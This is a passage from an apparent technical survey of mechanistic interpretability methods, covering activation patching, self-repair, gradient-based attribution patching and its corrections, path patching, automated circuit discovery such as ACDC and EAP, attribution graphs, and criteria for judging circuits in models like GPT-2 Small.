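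Zhang and Nanda tested only the restoring direction, on models of up to about 6 billion parameters, so their comparison of scores and contrasts may not carry over to the corrupting direction. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, a June 2026 preprint by Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, reports that corrupting has become the default for ranking components.

### When another component takes over

If two heads each supply the name "Mary" and either is enough, corrupting one leaves the answer unchanged, as in the OR circuit. Mueller compares this with two people who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken the bottle without the other, but it would be odd to conclude from this that neither rock broke it.

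Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, and distinguish it from *preemption*, in which one cause acts and the other would have acted in its absence. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated overdetermination in a large language model, although redundancy is common in trained networks. Researchers had already seen preemption in the name task. When they ablated the name movers in GPT-2 Small, other heads that had contributed little, called *backup heads*, began to do similar work.

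Mueller says that in a case of preemption, ordinary ablation would reveal the first cause but not the backup. This is true only if the backup is imperfect. With a perfect backup, ablating the name mover head would leave the score unchanged, so it would reveal neither head.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how complete the compensation was in a model with 7 billion parameters. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they compared how much each layer's output directly raised the logit of the model's top answer with how far that logit fell when they ablated the layer. Without compensation, the fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, but in most layers it was smaller.

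Two changes in later layers explained the difference. A later attention layer often increased its contribution, which gave the Hydra effect its name. Some later MLP layers, which normally reduce the logit of the top answer, reduced it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of what the ablation had removed. A layer that contributed 1.0 to the logit would therefore appear to contribute only about 0.3.

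An earlier explanation was that models learn backups from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as the general cause because their model was trained without dropout. They suggested that training may occasionally break components even without dropout, which would reward robustness, but they had no evidence for this.

Their prompts all tested factual recall, and they ablated whole layers. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads in several model families on general text and still found compensation in many later layers. They define *self-repair* as the change in the correct word's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

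The amount of self-repair varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes the model overcompensated, and the right answer became more likely after the ablation. So researchers can't correct for self-repair by assuming that every head loses a fixed share of its effect.

Not all self-repair comes from another component taking over. Before the model calculates its logits, layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. A useful head often points in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing its output shortens the vector. The model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda write the resulting change in the logit as

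Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δdirect

where S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation and Δdirect is the change in the head's direct contribution. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. A 2% change in the divisor has hidden more than half of the head's contribution, although no other component has responded at all. The researchers estimate that this mechanism may account for about 30% of self-repair.

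It also makes the type of ablation matter. For one head in a small model, zero ablation reduced the divisor on all of the tokens where the head contributed most, mean ablation on 99% of them and resampling on 91%. For another head, zero ablation could raise the correct word's logit even where the head had been supporting that word.

A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. McGrath and colleagues even suggest that a network may be best able to withstand the loss of its most important components.

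### Interaction effects

In AND circuits, OR circuits and backups, the effect of one component depends on the state of the others. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who include Mueller, make this dependence measurable.

In the running example, restoring the head in the corrupted run raised the score from −1.0 to 1.0, an effect of 2.0. Suppose that corrupting the same head in the clean run lowers the score only from 3.0 to 2.5, an effect of 0.5. The difference between the two effects is the interaction:

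interaction = corrupting effect − restoring effect = 0.5 − 2.0 = −1.5

A negative interaction means the head matters less when the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt, as in the OR circuit, and a positive one means it matters more, as in the AND circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the corrupting effect the *natural indirect effect* and the restoring effect the *pure indirect effect*. Pearl used *natural indirect effect* for what they call the pure effect, so readers should check which run supplies the baseline.

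They prove an upper limit on the size of the interaction:

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × K

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in everything that reaches later layers by other routes, and K measures how sharply the later computation curves. If the later computation were linear, K would be zero and the two directions would always agree.

Corrupting a component and restoring it can have very different effects when the clean and corrupted runs are far apart. Suppose the output is m × b, where m is the component and b is everything else, and both are 1 in the clean run. If both are 0.9 in the corrupted run, corrupting m in the clean run lowers the output by 0.1, and restoring m in the corrupted run raises it by 0.09. If both are 0 in the corrupted run, corrupting m lowers the output by 1, but restoring it has no effect because b is still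 0.

Experiments by Vaidyanathan and colleagues fit this account. They ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small by each effect and compared the rankings. For subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ by one word, the rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.996). In the name task, the correlation was 0.919 with a simple name swap but 0.509 with three unrelated names. With unrelated names in the larger GPT-2 Medium, it fell to 0.15. They also gradually moved the activation of each of six heads with different roles from its clean to its corrupted value, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

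Restoring and corrupting rank the heads differently, and neither ranking is simply the right one. The name mover with the largest restoring effect (2.575) had an interaction of −2.281, which left a corrupting effect of only 0.294 and moved the head from first place to twelfth. Four backup heads ranked between 4th and 12th by restoring effect but between 15th and 128th by corrupting effect.

Ranking by restoring misses different heads. Nine heads help to detect that a name has appeared before. All nine ranked in the top 26 when the researchers corrupted them, but only one did when they restored them. The corrupted prompt has three unrelated names and no repeats, so restoring one of these heads gives the rest of the model little information it can use.

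This result qualifies the earlier advice to choose similar prompts. A name swap makes the two directions agree, but partly by leaving some heads out of the comparison. Both versions of the sentence contain a repeated name, so heads that detect repetition respond more similarly to them. In GPT-2 Small, one induction head ranked second with three unrelated names, but under the swap that head and three other induction heads all dropped out of the top 26. Choices like this are one reason two analysts can report different circuits for the same behaviour.

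### Ablating components together

If corrupting either of two heads alone has no effect but corrupting both removes the behaviour, the model needed at least one of them on those prompts. Corrupting heads one at a time could not have shown this. Restoring heads one at a time would also find a simple OR pair, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using both directions. Mueller extends the advice to cases without paired prompts, where a researcher can ablate a component when it is active and inject a high activation when it isn't.

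Patching in both directions can still miss components that matter. Suppose a behaviour needs any two of three heads. Corrupting one head in a clean run leaves two intact, so the behaviour survives, and restoring one head in a corrupted run leaves the other two corrupted, so the behaviour stays absent. Each head looks irrelevant in both tests, and only patching heads in pairs will show that they matter.

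The effect of patching several activations together may not equal the sum of their individual effects. Zhang and Nanda restored groups of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, as Meng's team had done, and compared the results with the sums of the single-layer effects. The highest joint effects were between 1.4 and 1.75 times as large as the highest sums. A peak at layer 15 in a plot of joint effects therefore describes the whole group of layers around it.

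Ablating more components can do less damage. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the 26 heads in the published name circuit, the logit difference fell by about 4.75, but when they corrupted all 144 heads in the model, it fell by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit helped the model when the circuit was intact but pushed it towards the wrong name when the circuit was corrupted. A large drop after a joint ablation may therefore come partly from how the remaining components behave under unusual conditions.

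Joint ablation can also test whether a head acts as a backup. When the researchers corrupted the name movers, the effect of corrupting one backup head rose from 0.05 to 0.31, as expected if it had taken over some of their function. But the effect hardly changed for three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers. These results don't strictly conflict with the original study, which measured direct contributions after mean ablation, but they show that whether a head counts as a backup can depend on the measurement.

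A joint ablation can't show which of two redundant heads produced the answer in the ordinary run. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component that acts in the intact network is responsible, or those that compensate for its loss, and leave the question open. Measuring each head's direct contribution in an ordinary run helps if one head is active and the other idle, but may not identify either as responsible if both are active.

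The main obstacle is the number of combinations. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets in total. The original team found the backup heads because they already had an idea of what the name movers did and ablated them as a group. When there is no such hypothesis, Mueller suggests a greedy search, which adds one component at a time to the set and keeps the one with the largest effect. In an OR circuit, however, corrupting any single component has no effect, so the search has no basis for choosing the first one. Gradient estimates greatly reduce the computation needed for each patch, but they don't reduce the number of subsets.

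## Estimating patches with gradients

Patching components one at a time is too slow in a large model. Chinchilla 70B, a 2022 language model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron once per token. Patching each one exactly requires a separate run of the model, so at one run per second, a single pair of prompts would take 85 years. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) therefore recommend estimating every component's effect first, then exactly patching only those with the largest estimates.

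### Attribution patching

The gradient of a score with respect to an activation is the rate at which the score changes when the activation changes slightly. A backward pass, which starts at the output and works back through the layers, calculates the gradients for all the activations at once. *Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, multiplies each gradient by the change that a patch would make:

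estimated effect = gradient × (new activation − old activation)

Suppose a head outputs 4 along some direction on the original Mary and John prompt and 1 on the prompt with the other giver. If the gradient of the logit difference along that direction is 0.5, the estimated effect of the patch is 0.5 × (1 − 4) = −1.5. Estimating this for every component takes one forward pass per prompt and one backward pass. Taking the gradient from the clean run estimates the effect of corrupting a component, while taking it from the corrupted run estimates the effect of restoring one.

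Researchers had long used gradients to find which parts of the input, rather than the model, affected the output. For example, they might colour the words of a film review by their influence on its predicted sentiment. In that literature, a "feature" is a word or pixel of the input. For the Mary and John prompt, this method could show that the second "John" matters, but not which heads process it.

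Sundararajan and colleagues published *integrated gradients* in 2017 as part of this work on inputs. The method averages the gradient at several points between a neutral input and the real one, because the gradient at a single point can be misleading. Researchers later applied the same averaging to activations inside the network.

### A worked example

Suppose the score is M(a) = a² and a patch raises a from 1 to 3. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at a = 1 is 2, so attribution patching gives 2 × 2 = 4, half the true effect, because the gradient increases between a = 1 and a = 3. The next term in the Taylor series is half the second derivative times the square of the change, or ½ × 2 × 2² = 4. Adding it gives the true effect of 8.

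The *reliability score* is the size of this second-order term divided by the size of the first estimate, here 4/4 = 1. A score near 0 means curvature hardly matters, and a score of 1 means the omitted term is as large as the estimate.

Attribution patching does much worse when a unit is *saturated*, meaning that its output barely responds to small changes in its input. When a head divides its attention between two words, the weight on the first is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the difference between the words' attention scores. At z = 6, the weight is 0.998 and the gradient is only 0.0025. If a patch lowers z to −2, the weight falls to 0.12, a drop of about 0.88, but the gradient gives an estimated drop of only 0.02.

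| | a² from 1 to 3 | Saturated attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 8 | −0.88 |
| Gradient estimate | 4 | −0.02 |
| Second-order term | 4 | −0.08 |
| Corrected estimate | 8 | −0.10 |
| Reliability score | 1 | 4 |

The second-order term corrects very little of the error for the attention weight, although the reliability score does indicate that the estimate may be unreliable. A better approach is to divide the change into short steps and recalculate the derivatives at each one. Five steps with second-order terms give −0.92. Integrated gradients also uses short steps, but without the second-order terms.

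### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, a June preprint now listed as a NeurIPS paper, apply this analysis to language models. They write the error as

true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

where δ is the change in the activation, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score (the Hessian), and Φ is everything the first two terms of the series leave out. H would be far too large to store, but differentiating the gradient a second time gives the product Hδ directly. This Hessian-vector product (HVP) costs one more backward pass.

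Zhang and Wang distinguish two sources of curvature. *Local* curvature is the bend in a neuron's own activation function, and *network-level* curvature is the bend in the final score after the change passes through all the later layers. Network-level curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimates with local curvature produced errors above 750%. Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the later layers.

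For neurons, their measurements suggest the opposite. Patching a neuron just before or just after its activation function has the same effect on later layers, so only the estimate made before the function can have error from that function's curvature. In Pythia 410M, the typical error was 35% before the function and 4% after it, which suggests that most of the error was local. The local correction they tested seems to use the curvature of the neuron's output without multiplying by how strongly that output affects the score. This omission could explain both the huge errors and the missing correlation. Their conclusion is safer for attention heads, because they measured each head's output, which comes after its softmax. Estimates for neurons should use the activation after the function, as Kramár and colleagues did.

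### Screen, flag and fix

Zhang and Wang propose a three-step procedure:

1. **Screen** every component with attribution patching.
2. **Flag** those whose reliability score exceeds a threshold, such as 0.3.
3. **Fix** the flagged estimates by adding the second-order term, in several steps if the change is large.

In Pythia 410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but nearly two thirds of the flagged components had smaller errors. Zhang and Wang report that, with a threshold of 0.1, fixing only the flagged components achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. The 28% seems to leave out the computation needed for flagging. The reliability score already contains the second-order term, so once a researcher has calculated the score, the one-step fix takes no extra computation. Flagging saves time only when the fix takes more computation,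 as a multi-step correction or an exact patch does.

They tested the correction on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table shows some of their results for the five heads with the largest true effects in each test. The error is a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
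|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

The five-step correction worked very well on the name task in GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.1 8B, but it helped much less in Pythia 410M. In Pythia, a single step more than doubled the error, because the patch changed the activations so much that the curvature at the starting point poorly predicted the patch's effect.

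Integrated gradients for a single head should converge on the exact effect as the number of steps grows, because adding up the slope along the whole path gives the total change. But in Pythia the error was still about 18% after 35 steps. Unless the score changes very abruptly along the path, curvature probably doesn't explain all of this error. The estimates and the exact effects may be for slightly different interventions.

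The one-step correction can raise the rank of a component whose effect attribution patching underestimates. In GPT-2 Small, for example, a head in layer 4 that detects repeated names had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so a researcher who checked only the top 20 would have missed it. The head's reliability score was 1.32, and the correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

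The one-step correction took 2.2 seconds per prompt in Pythia 410M, while plain attribution patching took 0.8. Running integrated gradients with ten steps separately for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take 25 GPU-days per task, compared with 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for the one-step correction on their larger models.

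### Other repairs

The other methods correct different faults, and two of them cost about the same as attribution patching.

| Method | What it corrects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| AtP* | Saturated attention, and effects that cancel | Under two extra forward passes, plus a backward pass per layer |
| Integrated gradients for edges | Curvature, with all components changing together | A forward and backward pass per step |
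| RelP | Unreliable gradients through nonlinear layers | Same as attribution patching |
| GIM | Redundancy in attention, and some other interactions | About the same as attribution patching |
| Guided-AP | Errors that components or prompts share | A sample of exact patches |

**AtP\***, by Kramár and colleagues, improves on attribution patching. When patching the queries and keys that determine where a head attends, it recalculates the softmax exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the network. In the saturated example, it would use the true change of −0.88 instead of −0.02.

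AtP* also addresses cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the estimate of the indirect part is 10% too large, the estimated total is 0.01. To reduce this error, AtP* repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. This helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt.

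Zhang and Wang found that AtP* reduced the typical error for heads in Pythia 410M from 4.4% to 2.9%, while their own correction reduced it to 1.0%. But they wrote their own version of AtP*, and they describe its second repair, and the computation that repair needs, differently from the original. The comparison therefore doesn't establish which method is better.

**Integrated gradients for edges** estimates the effects of connections between components. It saves time by moving all the activations from their clean to their corrupted values together, but this changes the quantity it estimates. Suppose the score is a × b and a patch would raise both a and b from 1 to 2. Changing a alone raises the score by 1. If both move together, the average gradient for a is 1.5, so the method estimates a's effect as 1.5. The extra 0.5 is half of the interaction between a and b.

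Zhang and Wang point out this difference, but their correction may have the same problem. They say it is fast because one Hessian-vector product covers all the components. In the a × b example, such a product also gives 1.5 for a, while plain attribution patching gives the correct value of 1. Isolating each component's own curvature would require a separate product for each component.

**RelP**, short for relevance patching, replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining outputs in terms of inputs. Its rules treat some quantities, including attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation, as constants during the backward pass. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared the method with exact patching on 100 prompt pairs from the name task. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the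 exact effects was 0.006 with the gradient and 0.956 with RelP.

That is a large gain for no extra computation, but a correlation would be just as high if every estimate were half the true value. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. Because the method holds attention weights constant, it also gives a score of zero to any component that works only by changing where a later head attends.

**GIM** (gradient interaction modifications) deals with a form of self-repair inside attention. Suppose a head gives two words a weight of 0.5 each, and both carry the value 1. Lowering either word's attention score moves its weight to the other word, so the output stays at 1 and both gradients are zero. Lowering both scores together would move the weight to words with other values. GIM approximates this joint effect by flattening the softmax during the backward pass, which spreads the weight over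 more words (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025, *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*).

GIM also holds the layer normalisation divisor constant and halves the gradient wherever two quantities that depend on the same activation are multiplied. For example, if the output is a² and a patch changes a from 3 to 0, the gradient gives an estimated fall of 18, and halving it gives the true fall of 9. But halving can also make the estimate worse. If a patch changes a from 1 to 3, the true rise is 8, and halving reduces the estimate from 4 to 2.

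GIM's measured performance depends on what it is used to estimate. One benchmark builds circuits from the highest-scoring connections and measures how much of the model's performance they recover. GIM averaged 2.13 on this benchmark, compared with 1.56 for integrated gradients for edges and 0.93 for plain attribution patching. On a second measure, how closely the circuits match the full model, GIM did about as well as integrated gradients. But when Zhang and Wang used GIM to estimate the effects of single heads, it was less accurate than plain attribution patching in almost every test. These results are compatible because Edin and colleagues designed GIM for joint effects.

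**Guided-AP** patches some components exactly and uses the results to correct the estimates for the rest. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, preprint, October 2026) found that many errors on the same prompt have the same sign. The method therefore patches a small, varied sample of components and adds the median error to every unmeasured estimate. If the sampled errors are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06, each of the other estimates rises by 0.02. The method then uses its remaining exact patches on the components with the largest estimates.

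This correction, using 256 exact patches per layer of 14,336 neurons, lowered the average error in Gemma 2 9B by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time only on the largest estimates. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the correction matters mainly to someone who needs accurate values for the rest.

A second version learns each component's average error from earlier prompts and corrects for it. For factual prompts, this reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% compared with plain attribution patching. On the name task in Qwen2.5 7B, it increased the error by 52%, probably because the exact patches came from prompts where the component's estimate was unusually large. Where the correction helped, Zhang and colleagues project that it would take 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as it uses.

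### The limits of a perfect estimate

Except for the methods that target joint effects, all these repairs are designed to reproduce the result of an exact patch, including anything misleading about it. If two heads are redundant, corrupting either one alone has no effect, so a perfect estimate for each is zero, and a researcher who runs exact patches only on components with large estimates will test neither. If both prompts contain a repeated name, accurate estimates for the heads that detect repetition may be close to zero. If a patch changes the output by pushing later layers into an unusual state, an accurate estimate will include that effect too.

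GIM avoids the first problem for redundancy within attention, but only by assuming that a patch changes all the interacting attention scores together. Edin and colleagues call this assumption naive because they cannot tell which scores a particular patch would change.

Gradient estimates take little compute, so it is practical to repeat the screening with gradients from both runs, several contrasting prompts and more than one score. A head that ranks highly when the contrasting prompt uses three unrelated names, but not when it swaps the names, is a good candidate for exact patching in both directions.

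## Finding a circuit and testing it

Exact patches and gradient estimates can both produce a ranked list of heads, but the list doesn't show which heads pass information to which others. An early head in the Mary and John task might raise the logit for "Mary" directly, or it might only change what a later head does. A circuit includes these connections, so finding one requires measuring effects along particular routes through the network.

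### Path patching

Because every component reads the residual stream, researchers treat each component as having a connection, or *edge*, to every later one. *Path patching* changes what one component (the sender) contributes to another (the receiver) without changing what the sender contributes to anything else. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the technique while studying the name task in GPT-2 Small. For one pair of heads, it works like this:

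1. Run the original prompt and a prompt with three unrelated names, and store the activations from both.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the other prompt, holding every other head at its original output. Store the input that the receiver now gets.
3. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the stored one. Let everything after the receiver compute as usual, and record the logit difference.

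Because step 2 freezes the other heads, the change can reach the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLP layers. If the receiver is the final set of logits, the run in step 2 already gives the result. If a head has a large effect under ordinary patching but none through this direct route, it must be acting through later heads.

Each pair of components requires its own runs, and *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small. Researchers working by hand therefore test the paths into one small group of receivers at a time. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extended the technique to any number of paths at once, according to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025).

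### How researchers found the name circuit

Wang's team worked backwards from the logits, at each stage looking for the heads that fed into the ones they had just found. A head's *queries* and *keys* determine where it attends, and its *values* carry the information it moves, so the team tested the routes into the queries, keys and values separately.

| Head type | What the heads do | How the team found them |
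|---|---|---|
| Name movers (3) | At the last token, attend to a name and copy it to the output | Patching their route to the logits lowered the logit difference |
| Negative name movers (2) | Lower the logit of the name they attend to | Patching their route to the logits raised the logit difference |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" | Routes into the name movers' queries |
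| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first | Routes into the S-inhibition heads' values |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", attend to "went", the word after the first | Routes into the S-inhibition heads' values |
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to "went" | Routes into the induction heads' keys |
| Backup name movers (8) | Copy the right name when the name movers are missing | Ablating all the name movers and testing routes to the logits again |

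The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. Seventeen are counted in the table, and the other nine are duplicate token, induction and previous token heads. The circuit finds the name that appears twice, excludes it and outputs the other one.

Path patching shows that a route matters but not what information it carries, so the team tested the proposed roles in other ways. To check that the name movers copy names, they fed each head the model's representation of a name and converted what the head wrote into logits. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

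Another experiment tested whether the early heads pass on the repeated name or the position of its first mention. Patching in outputs from sentences with a different position signal reduced the logit difference by at least 88% of the reduction from patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching in outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions produced less than 8% of that reduction. The early heads therefore seem to pass on mainly the position, which the S-inhibition heads use to steer the name movers away from that place in the sentence.

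The backup heads came as a surprise, because ablating all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%.

The 26 heads are not the whole mechanism, because the team left the MLP layers running throughout. Ablating any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them together made the model unable to do the task.

### Automating the search

Automated searches need a list of edges, pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, and a score. The analyst also sets a threshold for removing edges or chooses how many to keep.

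**ACDC** starts with the whole network as its circuit and works back from the output, permanently removing an edge if

KL(full model ‖ circuit without the edge) − KL(full model ‖ current circuit) < τ

where KL is the divergence between the two sets of predictions and τ is the threshold. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

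On the name task, ACDC missed the negative name movers when the score was the logit difference, because removing them improves that score. With KL divergence as the score, it found them only at very small thresholds.

**Edge attribution patching (EAP)** estimates the effect of every edge at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score an edge from component u to component v as

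(u's corrupted output − u's clean output) · (gradient of the score at v's input)

They then keep the edges with the largest absolute scores, which allows for components that work against the right answer. This takes no more runs than attribution patching for single components, whereas ACDC needs a forward pass for each edge it tests. (Syed and colleagues say that ACDC's cost grows exponentially with the number of components. With one test per edge, it grows roughly with the square of that number.)

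**EAP-IG**, the integrated-gradients version of EAP, averages the gradient over several blends of the clean and corrupted prompts' word vectors. Hanna and colleagues use five blends, which takes about five times as much computation as EAP. Averaging over blends also makes it possible to use KL divergence as the score. With plain EAP, every gradient would be zero, because the gradients are taken in the unpatched run, where the divergence is at its minimum.

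The three methods can return different circuits even when all their measurements are correct. Suppose two routes contribute a and b to the score, which is a + b capped at 1. Both contributions are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so either route alone is enough for a score of 1.

| Method | What happens | Routes kept |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Removing the first route changes nothing; removing the second would then lower the score to 0 | One |
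| EAP | Both gradients are zero on the clean prompt | Neither |
| EAP-IG | The score rises with both routes until each reaches 0.5, so each gets an average gradient of about 0.5 | Both |

The order in which ACDC tests the edges determines which route it keeps. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which improved results on their test task. In this example, though, EAP would discard both routes before ACDC could test them.

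Syed and colleagues judged each search method by how many edges it recovered from a circuit found by hand. EAP did better than ACDC on two of their three tasks, but on the one task where they checked, its scores were a poor match for the exact effects of patching (R² = 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit). Hanna and colleagues object that a circuit can overlap heavily with a known one and still not work. One circuit that EAP found for the name task contained 90% of the components in the manual circuit but recovered none of the model's performance. A circuit that lacks one essential link may not work even if it has all the others.

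Hanna and colleagues also compared circuits by performance instead of overlap on six tasks, and EAP-IG's circuits did at least as well as EAP's. Circuits built from exact patches sometimes did better than both, so some of the remaining error comes from the gradient estimates.

Other methods use gradient descent to learn which edges are unnecessary. Barez and colleagues say that these methods usually find smaller circuits, but that the result depends on random variation and training settings.

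### Circuits made of features

After finding a circuit of heads and MLP layers, researchers still have to work out what each part does. In 2024 Marks and colleagues used SAE latents as the parts and called the results *sparse feature circuits*. They used gradients to estimate each latent's effect on the output, kept the latents with large effects, and then estimated the connections between them. For "The keys to the cabinet", such a circuit might connect a latent for plural nouns to one that raises the logits of plural verbs. The circuit also includes the part of each activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so researchers can see how much of the behaviour depends on it.

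Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients for the estimates, which is slow because the computation it needs grows with the depth of the model. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used RelP to build circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia 70M. They report that these circuits were about as faithful as those built with integrated gradients but took less computation.

SAE latents describe what an activation contains, but not how an MLP layer produced it. A *transcoder* resembles an SAE but learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. In 2025 Ameisen, Lindsey and their colleagues at Anthropic replaced a model's MLP layers with *cross-layer transcoders*, in which a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They called the modified network a *replacement model*.

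Running one prompt through this model gives an *attribution graph*, in which the nodes are active latents and each edge shows how much one latent directly contributes to another. In simplified form,

contribution = source latent's activation × combined weight of the direct routes to the target

If a latent has an activation of 2 and its routes to the target latent have a combined weight of 0.3, the latent adds 0.6 to the target's input. The contributions add up because the researchers fix the attention weights and the layer normalisation divisor at their values from the original run, which makes every step between latents linear. Unlike EAP, which measures the effect of a difference between two prompts, an attribution graph describes a single prompt.

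Because an attribution graph holds the attention weights fixed, it can't explain why a head attends where it does. This would be a serious omission in the name task, because the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. The graph could show "Mary" passing through a name mover to the output, but not why the name mover attended to "Mary" rather than "John".

The transcoders also only approximate the MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part of each layer's output back in as an *error node*, which makes the replacement model's output on that prompt match the original's. An error node can affect later latents, but the graph doesn't show what it represents. Finally, researchers have to prune and group a graph's many nodes to make it readable, which may remove something important.

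To test a graph, researchers change latents in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that the model first identified Texas and then its capital, Austin. When they replaced the activity of the Texas latents with that of California latents, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the answer can depend on an intermediate step of identifying the state, but it doesn't test every edge in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

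### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the heads in circuit C work normally and every other head outputs its mean over sentences with three unrelated names. M is the full model, and K is a set of heads that the researcher removes from both the circuit and the model.

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so the circuit performs about as well as the full model.
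- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K within the circuit, so the circuit and the model respond alike to damage.
- **Minimality:** for every head v in the circuit, there is some K for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large, so each head makes a difference in at least one condition.

In the earlier example, a model has two separate routes to "Mary". The logit difference is 3 if at least one route works and 0 if neither does. A circuit containing only route A scores 3, so it is perfectly faithful. If K is route A, removing K leaves the circuit with nothing and a score of 0, while the model still has route B and scores 3. This difference of 3 shows that the circuit is incomplete.

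A circuit with both routes passes this test. If K is route B, then once K is removed, removing one head from route A lowers the score from 3 to 0. The definition of minimality allows the researcher to remove other heads first because removing that head changes nothing while route B still works.

The full model's score, F(M), was 3.56, and the 26-head circuit's score, F(C), was 0.46 lower, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. The team also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative name movers and three of the duplicate token and induction heads. Its score differed from the model's by only about 0.1, so a researcher who measured faithfulness alone could have preferred it to the larger circuit.

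The completeness tests only partly distinguished the two circuits. When the team removed random sets of heads or all the heads of one type, the simpler circuit often performed much worse than the model, while the 26-head circuit performed similarly to it. The team then searched for the sets whose removal made each circuit differ most from the model. They found differences of up to 3.09 for the 26-head circuit and about as large for the simpler one. They could not test every set, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets.

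Each of the 26 heads passed the minimality test, which required only that a head change the score by at least 1% of the model's original logit difference.

Other researchers usually express faithfulness as a ratio. Hanna and colleagues use the formula for a patching effect, but replace the patched score with the circuit's score. They look for circuits that contain 1–2% of the edges and have a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

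### Comparing circuits with chance and with each other

A faithfulness score of 0.85 means little if many other circuits of the same size would reach it. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing a circuit with random sets of components of the same size. A circuit that is no better than random has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring higher than all of 99 random ones. For the name task this is a weak test, because a random set of 26 heads would include all three name movers only about once in 190 draws. A circuit that passes it probably contains something important, but may not contain the right 26 heads.

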